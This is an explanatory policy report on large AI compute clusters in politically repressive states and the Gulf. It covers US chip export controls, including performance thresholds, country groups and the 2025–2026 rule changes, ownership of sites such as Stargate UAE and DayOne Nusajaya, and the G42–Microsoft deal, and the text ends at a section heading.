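# AI compute clusters in politically repressive states: export controls, security risks and developers' obligations

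## What are these clusters, and which repressive states have them?

A compute cluster is a set of AI chips, often tens of thousands of them, linked so that they can train or run AI models as one system. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, need the largest of these clusters, most of which are in the United States. China has its own large clusters, and since 2025 the monarchies of the Persian Gulf, above all the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, have announced projects that would rank among the largest in the world. China and the Gulf monarchies allow their people very little political freedom. The US government controls the export of most of the chips that a large project needs, so it can influence which projects go ahead. Developers that choose to build or rent clusters in these countries are also responsible for that decision.

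### Chips, power and models

To train a model, the developer runs very large amounts of data through the chips, which adjust billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the outputs improve. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips need very fast links because they exchange results throughout. During inference, the chips load the finished model's weights and compute an answer to a user's request. A single request needs only a few chips, so an operator can spread inference over many sites. Operators often use the same hardware for both training and inference.

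A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without paying for the training. Some developers publish their weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) uses "open-weight" for models whose trained weights third parties can download, run and adapt, as opposed to models they can reach only through the developer's remote interface. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. A site abroad that serves one of these private models must hold a copy of its weights, so it raises a security question even if no models are trained there.

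Builders usually describe a cluster by its electrical power, meaning either IT power or facility power. IT power is what the servers and the network between them draw. Facility power also includes cooling and other losses, which add 20 to 50 per cent according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in the GB200 version, draws about 1.2 kilowatts by itself. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a factor of 1.74, taken from the GB200 server rack, to include the rest of the server and the network, which gives about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. A further factor of 1.4 for cooling, its default for companies other than the biggest cloud providers, gives 2.9. A site with 100 megawatts of facility power therefore holds roughly 35,000 Blackwell chips, and a gigawatt site ten times as many. If the 100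 megawatts are IT power alone, the site holds about 48,000. The 2.1-kilowatt figure is consistent with the estimate in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 100,000 GB200 chips and more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and network equipment.

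Megawatts are a poor guide to computing power when sites use different chips, and chips differ a lot between countries. Epoch AI therefore also counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would match a site's peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese company's site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents, using Huawei's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a site with 169 megawatts but only about 32,000 H100-equivalents, because it runs on the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to meet US export limits. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* covers a Malaysian site with 473 megawatts and 584,000 H100-equivalents, using unrestricted Nvidia chips. That is about 190 H100-equivalents per megawatt for Alibaba, 480 for Huawei and over 1,200 for the Malaysian site. The measure somewhat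 understates the H20's usefulness for inference, which benefits from the chip's fast memory, but it reflects a real gap in training capacity.

### Which states count as repressive

Two long-running projects rate countries' political freedom. Freedom House, an American non-profit organisation, scores each country on 25 questions, with up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, and sorts the totals into free, partly free and not free. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, looks mainly at elections and the freedoms that make them meaningful. Its closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature. Its electoral autocracies hold such elections, but with too little freedom of speech and association, or too much manipulation, for them to be fair. In this report, a state counts as politically repressive if Freedom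 House rates it not free or V-Dem classes it as either type of autocracy.

In their 2025 editions, Freedom House rates the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and China as not free, and V-Dem classes all four as closed autocracies. Neither project has rated any of them differently for at least a decade. Singapore and Malaysia are harder to classify. Freedom House rates Singapore partly free while V-Dem calls it an electoral autocracy, so it counts as repressive by V-Dem's measure but not by Freedom House's. Malaysia is also partly free, and it is close enough to V-Dem's line between electoral autocracy and electoral democracy that a small change in its score can change its label. It would be odd to treat Malaysia and Saudi Arabia as the same kind of host.

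"Totalitarian" is a stronger word than either project uses, and it fits few of the states discussed here. The usual distinction between totalitarian and authoritarian regimes goes back to the political scientist Juan Linz. A totalitarian regime has a single centre of power, an official ideology that claims to govern all of life, and a mass party through which it makes people participate actively. An authoritarian regime also suppresses its rivals, but it leaves some room for businesses, religious bodies and other groups that it does not run, and it mostly wants its subjects to stay out of politics. North Korea is the standard current example of totalitarian rule, and China under Mao is a standard historical one. The Gulf monarchies are authoritarian. Their ruling families forbid political parties and imprison critics, but no mass party mobilises the population, and private and foreign companies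 do a great deal of business. Scholars disagree about China today. Its ruling party has an official ideology and cells inside private companies, and some scholars see a return to older practices under Xi Jinping. Many still call the country authoritarian because it allows ordinary commerce and private life a degree of freedom that Mao did not.

Whether a state is authoritarian matters because no independent court or opposition can stop its ruler from setting a contract aside. Such a government can still honor a contract with a foreign company for decades, which is why American companies are willing to build in the Gulf.

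### Three arrangements

The phrase "AI compute in repressive states" covers at least three different arrangements, and a cluster's location does not determine who controls it.

A US developer or cloud company may run the cluster itself in such a state, as Amazon's cloud division does with its data centres in the Gulf. The company decides who the customers are and who may enter the building, but the host government controls the land, the power supply and the police. The main concern is what that government could seize, copy or demand.

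In other cases, a state-backed local company buys the chips. The clearest case is Humain, the AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Such an operator is close to being an arm of the government, so the government has little left to seize, and the main concern is how the company uses the chips. It might, for instance, work for the security services or give a third party access that the US licence did not allow.

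In the remaining arrangement, a company from a repressive state rents chips or runs its own data centre in another country, which need not be repressive. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, is the best-known location. The Star's *How Malaysia’s data centres became the engine powering China’s AI ambitions* (2025) traces the business back to the late 2010s, when Alibaba's cloud division opened a Malaysian data centre to serve local companies, then an ordinary commercial step. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* lists ByteDance and Tencent among the Chinese companies now there, alongside American ones. Because no chips enter China, rules about shipments to China do not by themselves cover this work. The location of the customer's or its parent company's headquarters matters far more than the host country's politics.

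Actual projects mix these forms. OpenAI is due to use Stargate UAE, a cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* judges G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to the ruling family, to be the likely owner of the chips. The project therefore raises both sets of worries. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as further partners. In Malaysia, outsiders often cannot tell which arrangement a cluster has. For example, Epoch AI records the owner of the chips at DayOne Nusajaya, one of the largest AI sites in the world, as unknown.

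### Where the compute is

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's listing covered 99 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. It counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are close together, normally within ten kilometres, so a single entry may contain more than one cluster. The five largest are all in the United States. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, leads with 1,246 megawatts and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, ahead of the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts. The largest known AI site outside the United States is DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, which ranked fifth in the world in Epoch AI's listing a few days earlier, before Meta's Prometheus displaced it.

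This list is not a reliable guide to national shares. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46 per cent of the world's working AI compute, with a range from 30 to 79 per cent, and it includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make its coverage less lopsided. The best figures for shares by country are older. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance and China had 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI's separate database of chip clusters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union below 5 per cent. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, built the Epoch AI database from public information on more than 500 systems, so a state could probably hide a cluster from it.

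Ownership is even more concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI attributes chips to their owners, wherever the chips are located.

China's position looks weaker when single sites are compared. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger at 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has since grown, and the ratio is now about 5.5 per cent on the newer figures. China may have larger clusters that nobody outside the country has found.

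The biggest Gulf projects are still plans or building sites. As of 18 November 2026, Epoch AI listed Stargate UAE as having no working capacity. It projected 200 megawatts for December 2026 and a full gigawatt for January 2028. With 2028 chips, a gigawatt would provide about two million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has now. The projection deserves some caution because Epoch's latest satellite image is a year old and shows two buildings partly complete, with no clear sign of the others, and because a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman ran more than a year late. In Saudi Arabia, Semafor reports, Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034, and was still discussing the electricity supply with the energy minister and power companies. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* describes a framework agreement that would give xAI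 its first large site outside the United States.

Speed explains much of the attraction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the returns on a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. They estimate that getting from approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Each year of delay costs an American site about $550 million out of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, which is more than doubling the price of electricity would cost it. Their baseline leaves out the war between the United States and Iran, which could push the UAE well down the ranking if it dragged on. Johor owes its boom to limits in neighbouring Singapore. Fortune (2025) reports that Singapore stopped new data centres in 2019, when they were using 7 per cent of its electricity, and that investors went across the border.

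Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that the countries hosting the buildout will shape who controls AI and what values it carries, and that democracies should therefore keep most of the buildout among themselves. They may be right, but the inference from hosting to control is weak. If an American company owns the chips and runs the building, the host country has less control than the cluster's location suggests.

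### Who operates the data centres

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) investigates how often that is the case. It starts from the legal principle that a state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory but may also claim jurisdiction over its own nationals abroad, including companies. An American operator in Riyadh is therefore answerable to two governments, and which prevails depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation.

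The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, all outside the United States. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024. For each country, they asked an AI search tool the same question about "sovereign compute projects", ran ordinary searches where that gave no clear result, and checked every entry by hand. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied chips or money. Since few projects publish their computing capacity, they used reported investment, which totalled $360 billion, as a stand-in.

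US companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the figures were 27 and 56 per cent. Chinese companies' projects accounted for 5 per cent of the value, most of it inside China. Domestic operators accounted for a confirmed 11 per cent, a low share for governments that have paid for "sovereign" infrastructure. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries where both American and Chinese companies operated projects.

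No operator could be identified for 36 per cent of the value, which is a large gap in the data. Excluding that part raises the American share to about 75 per cent. Richardson and colleagues also combine their result with an outside estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is on American soil, and calculate that 76 per cent of global capacity is within reach of US jurisdiction (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). For general computing this is probably too high, as the researchers acknowledge, because it applies the 48 per cent to China as well, where American operators run almost nothing. For AI clusters, using Epoch AI's shares and counting no American operators in China gives a roughly similar figure of about 81 per cent (75 per cent, plus 56 per cent of the remaining 10). The sample may be out of date, however, because it closed before the large Gulf projects of 2025, in several of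 which a state-backed local company is to own the chips.

The table lists the best-documented large project in each of the main host states. Malaysia is included more because of its foreign tenants than because of its own government.

| Host state | Main project | Size and stage | Chips: owner and user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Stargate UAE, part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | Under construction; 1 gigawatt projected for January 2028 | Probably G42; OpenAI | Epoch AI, SiliconANGLE |
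| Saudi Arabia | Humain's data centre with xAI | Framework agreement for at least 500 megawatts | Owner not settled in public; xAI | Middle East AI News |
| China | Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia | Operating at 170 megawatts | Huawei; users not public | Epoch AI |
| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya in Johor | Operating at 473 megawatts | Unknown | Epoch AI |

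## How do US export rules decide where advanced chips may go?

Of the large foreign clusters described so far, only Huawei's runs on chips that no American company designed. The others use Nvidia chips, so their owners depend on US export law. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces that law, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports between foreign countries, and transfers between users inside a foreign country. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for builders and operators, treats access to competitive chips as critical to the business of any site abroad.

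### The exporter's test

An exporter first classifies the product under the EAR, which give each kind of controlled item a number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers and servers that contain them fall under 4A090. Paragraphs ending in ".z" cover products whose main entry is elsewhere on the list, such as a server with strong encryption that contains a 3A090 chip. Together, these products are usually called advanced computing items.

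The next factor is the destination. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:5 contains states under a US arms embargo, D:4 contains states that the United States considers a missile technology concern, and D:1 contains states that it considers a broader national security concern. Country Group A:5, the most favoured group, consists mostly of allies. A country can be in several groups at once, and the EAR use the same groups for many products besides chips.

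For advanced computing items, the exporter must also find out where the recipient and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, are headquartered. Under this headquarters test, the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. The exporter also checks the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive US goods. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's effect to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it soon suspended the extension. BIS (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026, and a digest of later notices in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) gives 10 January 2027 as the new date.

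Some uses require a licence regardless of the country or company involved. They include work on weapons of mass destruction and, since November 2026, renting large amounts of computing power to companies from embargoed states. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of such a use. The EAR defines knowledge to include awareness that the use is highly probable, so a company cannot avoid the requirement by failing to ask. BIS can also require a licence for a named product by writing to a single company, without publishing a rule. In August 2022 it sent such an "is-informed" letter to Nvidia about A100 and H100 chips for China, six weeks before the first public chip controls.

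If any of these checks shows that the shipment needs a licence, the exporter looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. If none fits, the exporter applies for a licence from BIS, which consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments. The outcome then depends heavily on the review policy for the destination. BIS refuses almost every application under a presumption of denial, but may approve one based on its facts under case-by-case review.

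### How BIS measures a chip

Speed is the main difference between an ordinary chip and an advanced one in the EAR. BIS measures it as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations a second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is the operation rate on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. Chips typically handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same result for both.

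An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 989 × 16 is about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it performs about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 gives almost the same result. Where the results differ, the exporter uses the highest. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high, but the chip reaches them only when it can skip zeros in the data, and BIS does not count them.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a, the strictest paragraph. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. BIS also calculates a chip's performance density by dividing its TPP by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under 3A090.a if its density is at least 5.92. Without the density limit, a manufacturer could split one large processor into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and sell them together. A lower band, 3A090.b,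 covers some weaker chips.

The H20, the weakened chip at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, falls just below all of these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, below one of the lower band's limits, 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, below the other limit, 3.2. Exporting the H20 required no licence until April 2025, when BIS imposed a requirement by letter. Like the count in H100-equivalents, TPP leaves out memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

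For limits on whole shipments or sites, BIS has applicants add up the TPP of every chip. For example, the control on remote access starts at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and other firms build them into servers in Asia. A server can travel from Taiwan to Johor without entering the United States, but BIS still claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Every leading chip manufacturer uses American design software and machines, so in practice almost every advanced AI chip is subject to the EAR.

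The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items is in § 734.9(h) of the EAR. In October 2022 it covered items going to China. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in January 2025, extended it worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope when it cancelled most of the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. A foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains so when it is built into a foreign-made board or server (National Law Review, 2026).

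The same authority lets BIS restrict whom foreign factories make chips for. In October 2023 it added two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a factory needs a BIS licence to deliver chips it makes for them. BIS also presumes that certain chips from the most advanced production lines are 3A090.a data-centre chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS removed two of the ways to rebut this presumption for designers that are located, or have parent companies, in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 or five other countries. These designers now generally need BIS's approval.

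In May 2025 BIS went further and warned companies that using Chinese AI chips, including particular Huawei Ascend models, could violate US export controls, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. The reasoning is that the chips were probably made with American technology and without a licence. The warning has little practical effect on Huawei's own site in Inner Mongolia, where US officials cannot enforce it. A company that sells in the United States or buys American parts faces a much greater risk of penalties. In June 2026 BIS announced that the German manufacturer Robert Bosch would pay a $36 million penalty for violations involving shipments to Huawei.

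### From China to the whole world, 2022 to 2025

The first chip controls, issued in October 2022, applied to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) describes their aim as limiting the development and production in China of certain semiconductors and the equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence if it had both a computing-power score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that ran at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but almost all the computing power of the restricted chips, and legally sold them to Chinese customers for about a year.

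BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November. The rule removed the link-speed criterion and introduced performance density. BIS was also worried that Chinese buyers would get chips through third countries, so it extended the licence requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for members also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. This added more than 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and the other Gulf monarchies, which were covered because they were in D:4, the missile technology group. The rule also introduced the headquarters test, which covered Chinese companies in countries on none of these lists.

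A Gulf operator now needed a separate licence for each purchase. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) offered a faster route by letting BIS review and approve a data centre once, after which suppliers could ship to it without individual licences. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that the programme covered the most powerful chips and servers but excluded data centres in D:5 countries. It also excluded items that BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons.

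In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days, BIS tried to replace this arrangement with a global system. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then relaxed the requirement by tier. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies and partners, whose companies could buy chips almost freely. D:5 countries and Macau formed the bottom tier and remained under a presumption of denial. All other countries, including the Gulf monarchies, Malaysia and Singapore, were in the middle tier and faced a quota.

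Each country's quota was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the quota would have allowed about 50,000 of them. Because BIS set the quota in TPP, a country could have imported fewer chips as chips became faster. A GB200 chip has a TPP of about 40,000, so a country could have imported about 20,000 of them, enough for a site of less than 60 megawatts on the power figures given earlier. DayOne Nusajaya in Johor has 584,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twelve times the quota for all of Malaysia.

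Under a separate exception, each customer could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year outside the quota. According to JD Supra, the customer had to sign a certification, and the supplier had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s. More important for the Gulf, large American and allied cloud companies could apply for a "universal" approval and then build in middle-tier countries without using the quota. In return, under the BIS regulations, such a company could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7 per cent in any single middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. No other US chip rule has limited what share of its computing power an American company may build abroad.

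### Eighteen months without a settled rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Kharon, the administration complained that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

The announcement was a press release, so the rule's text remained in the regulations. Its 25 per cent limit was still there in late August 2026. According to Pillsbury, companies have to judge the risk themselves. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

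Non-enforcement also created a problem that BIS had apparently not foreseen. The Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test from § 744.23 of the EAR to § 742.6, making it part of the worldwide licence requirement that BIS was no longer enforcing (Holland & Knight, 2026). Exporters therefore asked whether they still needed a licence to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Malaysia. On one reading, the test no longer applied, and sales to these subsidiaries had been legal since May 2025.

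BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026, when its guidance confirmed that the requirement of November 2023 had remained in force throughout. A company that had shipped on the more generous reading learned a year late that BIS considered the shipments illegal. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* names Singapore, the UAE and Malaysia as places where an exporter cannot rely on the recipient's location alone.

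### The rules since 19 November 2026

The current text is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). As an interim final rule, it took effect immediately, on 19 November, but BIS is collecting comments until January 2027 and may still revise it. BIS writes "SI", for super intelligence, where older rules had "AI", because an executive order changed the official term. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the drafting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets that unusual statement as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all.

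The rule formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, ending the tiers, the control on model weights and the 2024 programme for data centres. An older programme of approved end users continues. Morrison Foerster says the licence requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 have been restored.

BIS then adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, meaning that someone there passes the chips on to a user or place that US law does not allow. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS reviews applications case by case and considers US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work and how far its government cooperates on enforcement. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a less favorable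 country group.

A supplier needs no licence to ship to a recipient in these five countries if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must instead report to BIS by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the report covers the parties and their ultimate parents; the final destination and any further end users; the product's classification, name, TPP and quantity; and the date. BIS thus gets a record of where American companies' chips are going in the five countries, but only after each shipment.

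Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on both the destination and the recipient. To send GB200 servers to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, it needs no licence if the recipient is Amazon, but it must file a monthly report. If the recipient is a Malaysian company, the supplier needs a licence, which BIS may or may not grant. It also needs one for a subsidiary of ByteDance, which counts as Chinese, and BIS will normally refuse. If the same servers go to Germany, the supplier needs neither a licence nor a monthly report for Amazon or a German company, but it still needs a licence for ByteDance's subsidiary. In Saudi Arabia it needs a licence for all three kinds of recipient, because the exemption for American companies covers only the five new countries. In every case the supplier must also find out who will rent the chips.

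BIS also used the rule's introduction to state how broadly it reads the headquarters test, which covers shipments "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as claiming that these words have always included cases where such a company is the direct or indirect buyer, even if someone else takes delivery. BIS invites companies that assumed otherwise to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable, and a court may have to decide whether an agency can settle the meaning of a 2023 rule in this way.

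Accounts of the rule differ on the UAE. Holland & Knight list a licence requirement for it, with an exception for transactions among pre-approved entities, while BIS's summary names only the five new countries. This is most likely because the rewritten section carries over the July 2026 arrangement, under which the UAE joined Country Group A:5 and BIS approved its government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence.

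| Destination | Reason for its treatment | Licence for advanced chips | Freedom House rating, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country Group D:5 and Macau | US arms embargo; Macau is part of China | Required; BIS normally refuses, with exceptions for some chips to China | Nearly all not free |
| D:1 and D:4, for example Saudi Arabia | National security or missile technology | Required | Saudi Arabia: not free |
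| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Diversion | Required, except for American recipients | Brazil: free; Thailand: not free; the others: partly free |
| UAE | Member of A:5 since July 2026 | Not required for the government and approved companies | Not free |
| Most other countries, for example Germany and Turkey | No special concern, or alliance | Not required because of the destination | Germany: free; Turkey: not free |

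### Embargoes, diversion and alliance

Country Group D:5, which covers countries under US arms embargoes, comes closest to a list of repressive states. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists its 24 members as of November 2026. Freedom House rates almost all of them not free, though it rates Lebanon partly free. The overlap exists because the United States often imposes an arms embargo after a coup, a civil war or severe abuses. But more than half of the about 60 countries that Freedom House rates not free are not in D:5.

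None of the Gulf monarchies is in D:5. Chip exports to the UAE needed licences from 2023 because it was in D:4, a group based on missile technology concerns, and BIS feared the chips would end up in China. BIS did not treat the UAE as an embargoed state, so a UAE company was never subject to the headquarters test merely for being from the UAE, and its licence applications did not face the presumption of denial that applies to Chinese companies.

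Repression does not explain membership of the favoured group, A:5, any better. Turkey, a NATO member that Freedom House rates not free, was in A:5 long before the UAE. The 2023 licence requirement covered Mongolia, which was in D:1 although Freedom House rates it free. The Diffusion Rule likewise put Switzerland, Poland and Israel in the same middle tier as Saudi Arabia.

Holland & Knight point out that the November 2026 rule bars chip designers headquartered outside Taiwan and Country Groups A:1 and A:5 from qualifying as "authorized" designers, and that this excludes designers from Israel, a close US ally that Freedom House rates free. Yet an Emirati designer would now meet the headquarters requirement. BIS has reason to worry about where a designer's chips end up, but membership in A:5 is only a rough indicator of that.

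American policy is therefore fairly consistent if its purpose is to keep computing power from China and other adversaries and to reward partners that help. When the US government grants a licence, or does not require one, it accepts the risk to its own security. That decision is poor evidence that it has judged the host country's treatment of its people to be acceptable.

### Human rights in licensing

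The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of the EAR, gives BIS a legal basis for taking that treatment into account, but does not require it to refuse a licence on these grounds. GAO, the audit office of Congress, summarises the act's purposes as national security and support for foreign policy and economic objectives. The act's statement of policy counts protecting human rights and promoting democracy as part of foreign policy.

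For a long time, the EAR gave human rights a definite role mainly for "crime control" items, such as handcuffs and fingerprint equipment. In October 2020, BIS announced that it would consider human rights in applications for almost all controlled goods, citing censorship, surveillance, detention and excessive use of force as examples. That policy is broad enough to cover AI chips because it does not depend on why BIS controls an item. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) identifies the reason for controlling the chips as "regional stability".

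The US has restricted particular companies' access to chips on human rights grounds. In October 2019 BIS put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, including the camera maker Hikvision and two of China's leading AI companies at the time, SenseTime and Megvii. From then on, suppliers needed a licence to sell them American chips of any power, three years before BIS controlled AI chips for China as a whole. BIS could use this precedent to refuse chips to a security service's supplier in any country, including the Gulf states.

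The evidence that repression affects how the rules treat whole countries is much weaker. BIS later described the target of the October 2022 controls as China's "military modernization and surveillance efforts", so repression at home was at least part of the argument. The introduction to the November 2026 rule lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms and disinformation as dangers of advanced AI, but not a government's surveillance of its own citizens. The review factors for the five new countries do not mention human rights either, unless one reads "foreign policy" to include them.

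The 2020 policy also applies only when someone seeks a licence. BIS reviews no application when an approved Emirati company imports chips or when Amazon equips a data centre in Thailand. These licence-free routes make trade easier for partners, but they also remove the review in which an official could ask about surveillance or political prisoners. When companies do apply, US law keeps the applications and the reasons for decisions largely confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether BIS has ever refused AI chips because of how a government treats its people.

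## How did the Gulf monarchies gain access to advanced chips?

After October 2023, the Gulf monarchies needed an American licence for every advanced chip they bought. By the end of 2026, the Emirati armed forces could import such chips without a licence, and the US government had agreed to approve up to 300,000 for Qatar. The Gulf governments bargained for this access by offering to avoid Chinese suppliers, to invest in the United States and, in the Emirati case, to help fight a war. In the published agreements, the US government does not ask any of them to change how it treats its own people.

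### G42's Chinese suppliers and the Microsoft deal

The bargaining began over G42, the Emirati AI company behind Stargate UAE. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, a Bloomberg report from November 2025, describes a group whose subsidiaries' work includes spacecraft and a national genomics project. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 had bought Chinese equipment and invested in Chinese companies, so American officials feared that it might give China chips or access to them. In January 2024 the chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42.

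A few months later Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board. To make the deal possible, G42 had promised to divest from Huawei. Around the same time, according to NDTV Profit, it told US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies. Microsoft said the partnership came with assurances to the American and Emirati governments about the security and responsible use of the technology. The full text of those assurances does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach or what the penalty would be.

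The deal put Microsoft, an American company, in a position to monitor G42 through a seat on its board. Microsoft has a reason to do this carefully, because it needs export licences of its own. But it also has $1.5 billion invested in G42, and a director sees board papers without inspecting the server rooms. The promises did not end suspicion in Washington. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes the State Department hinting at continued concern after the 2025 agreements, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei.

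### The May 2025 frameworks and Stargate UAE

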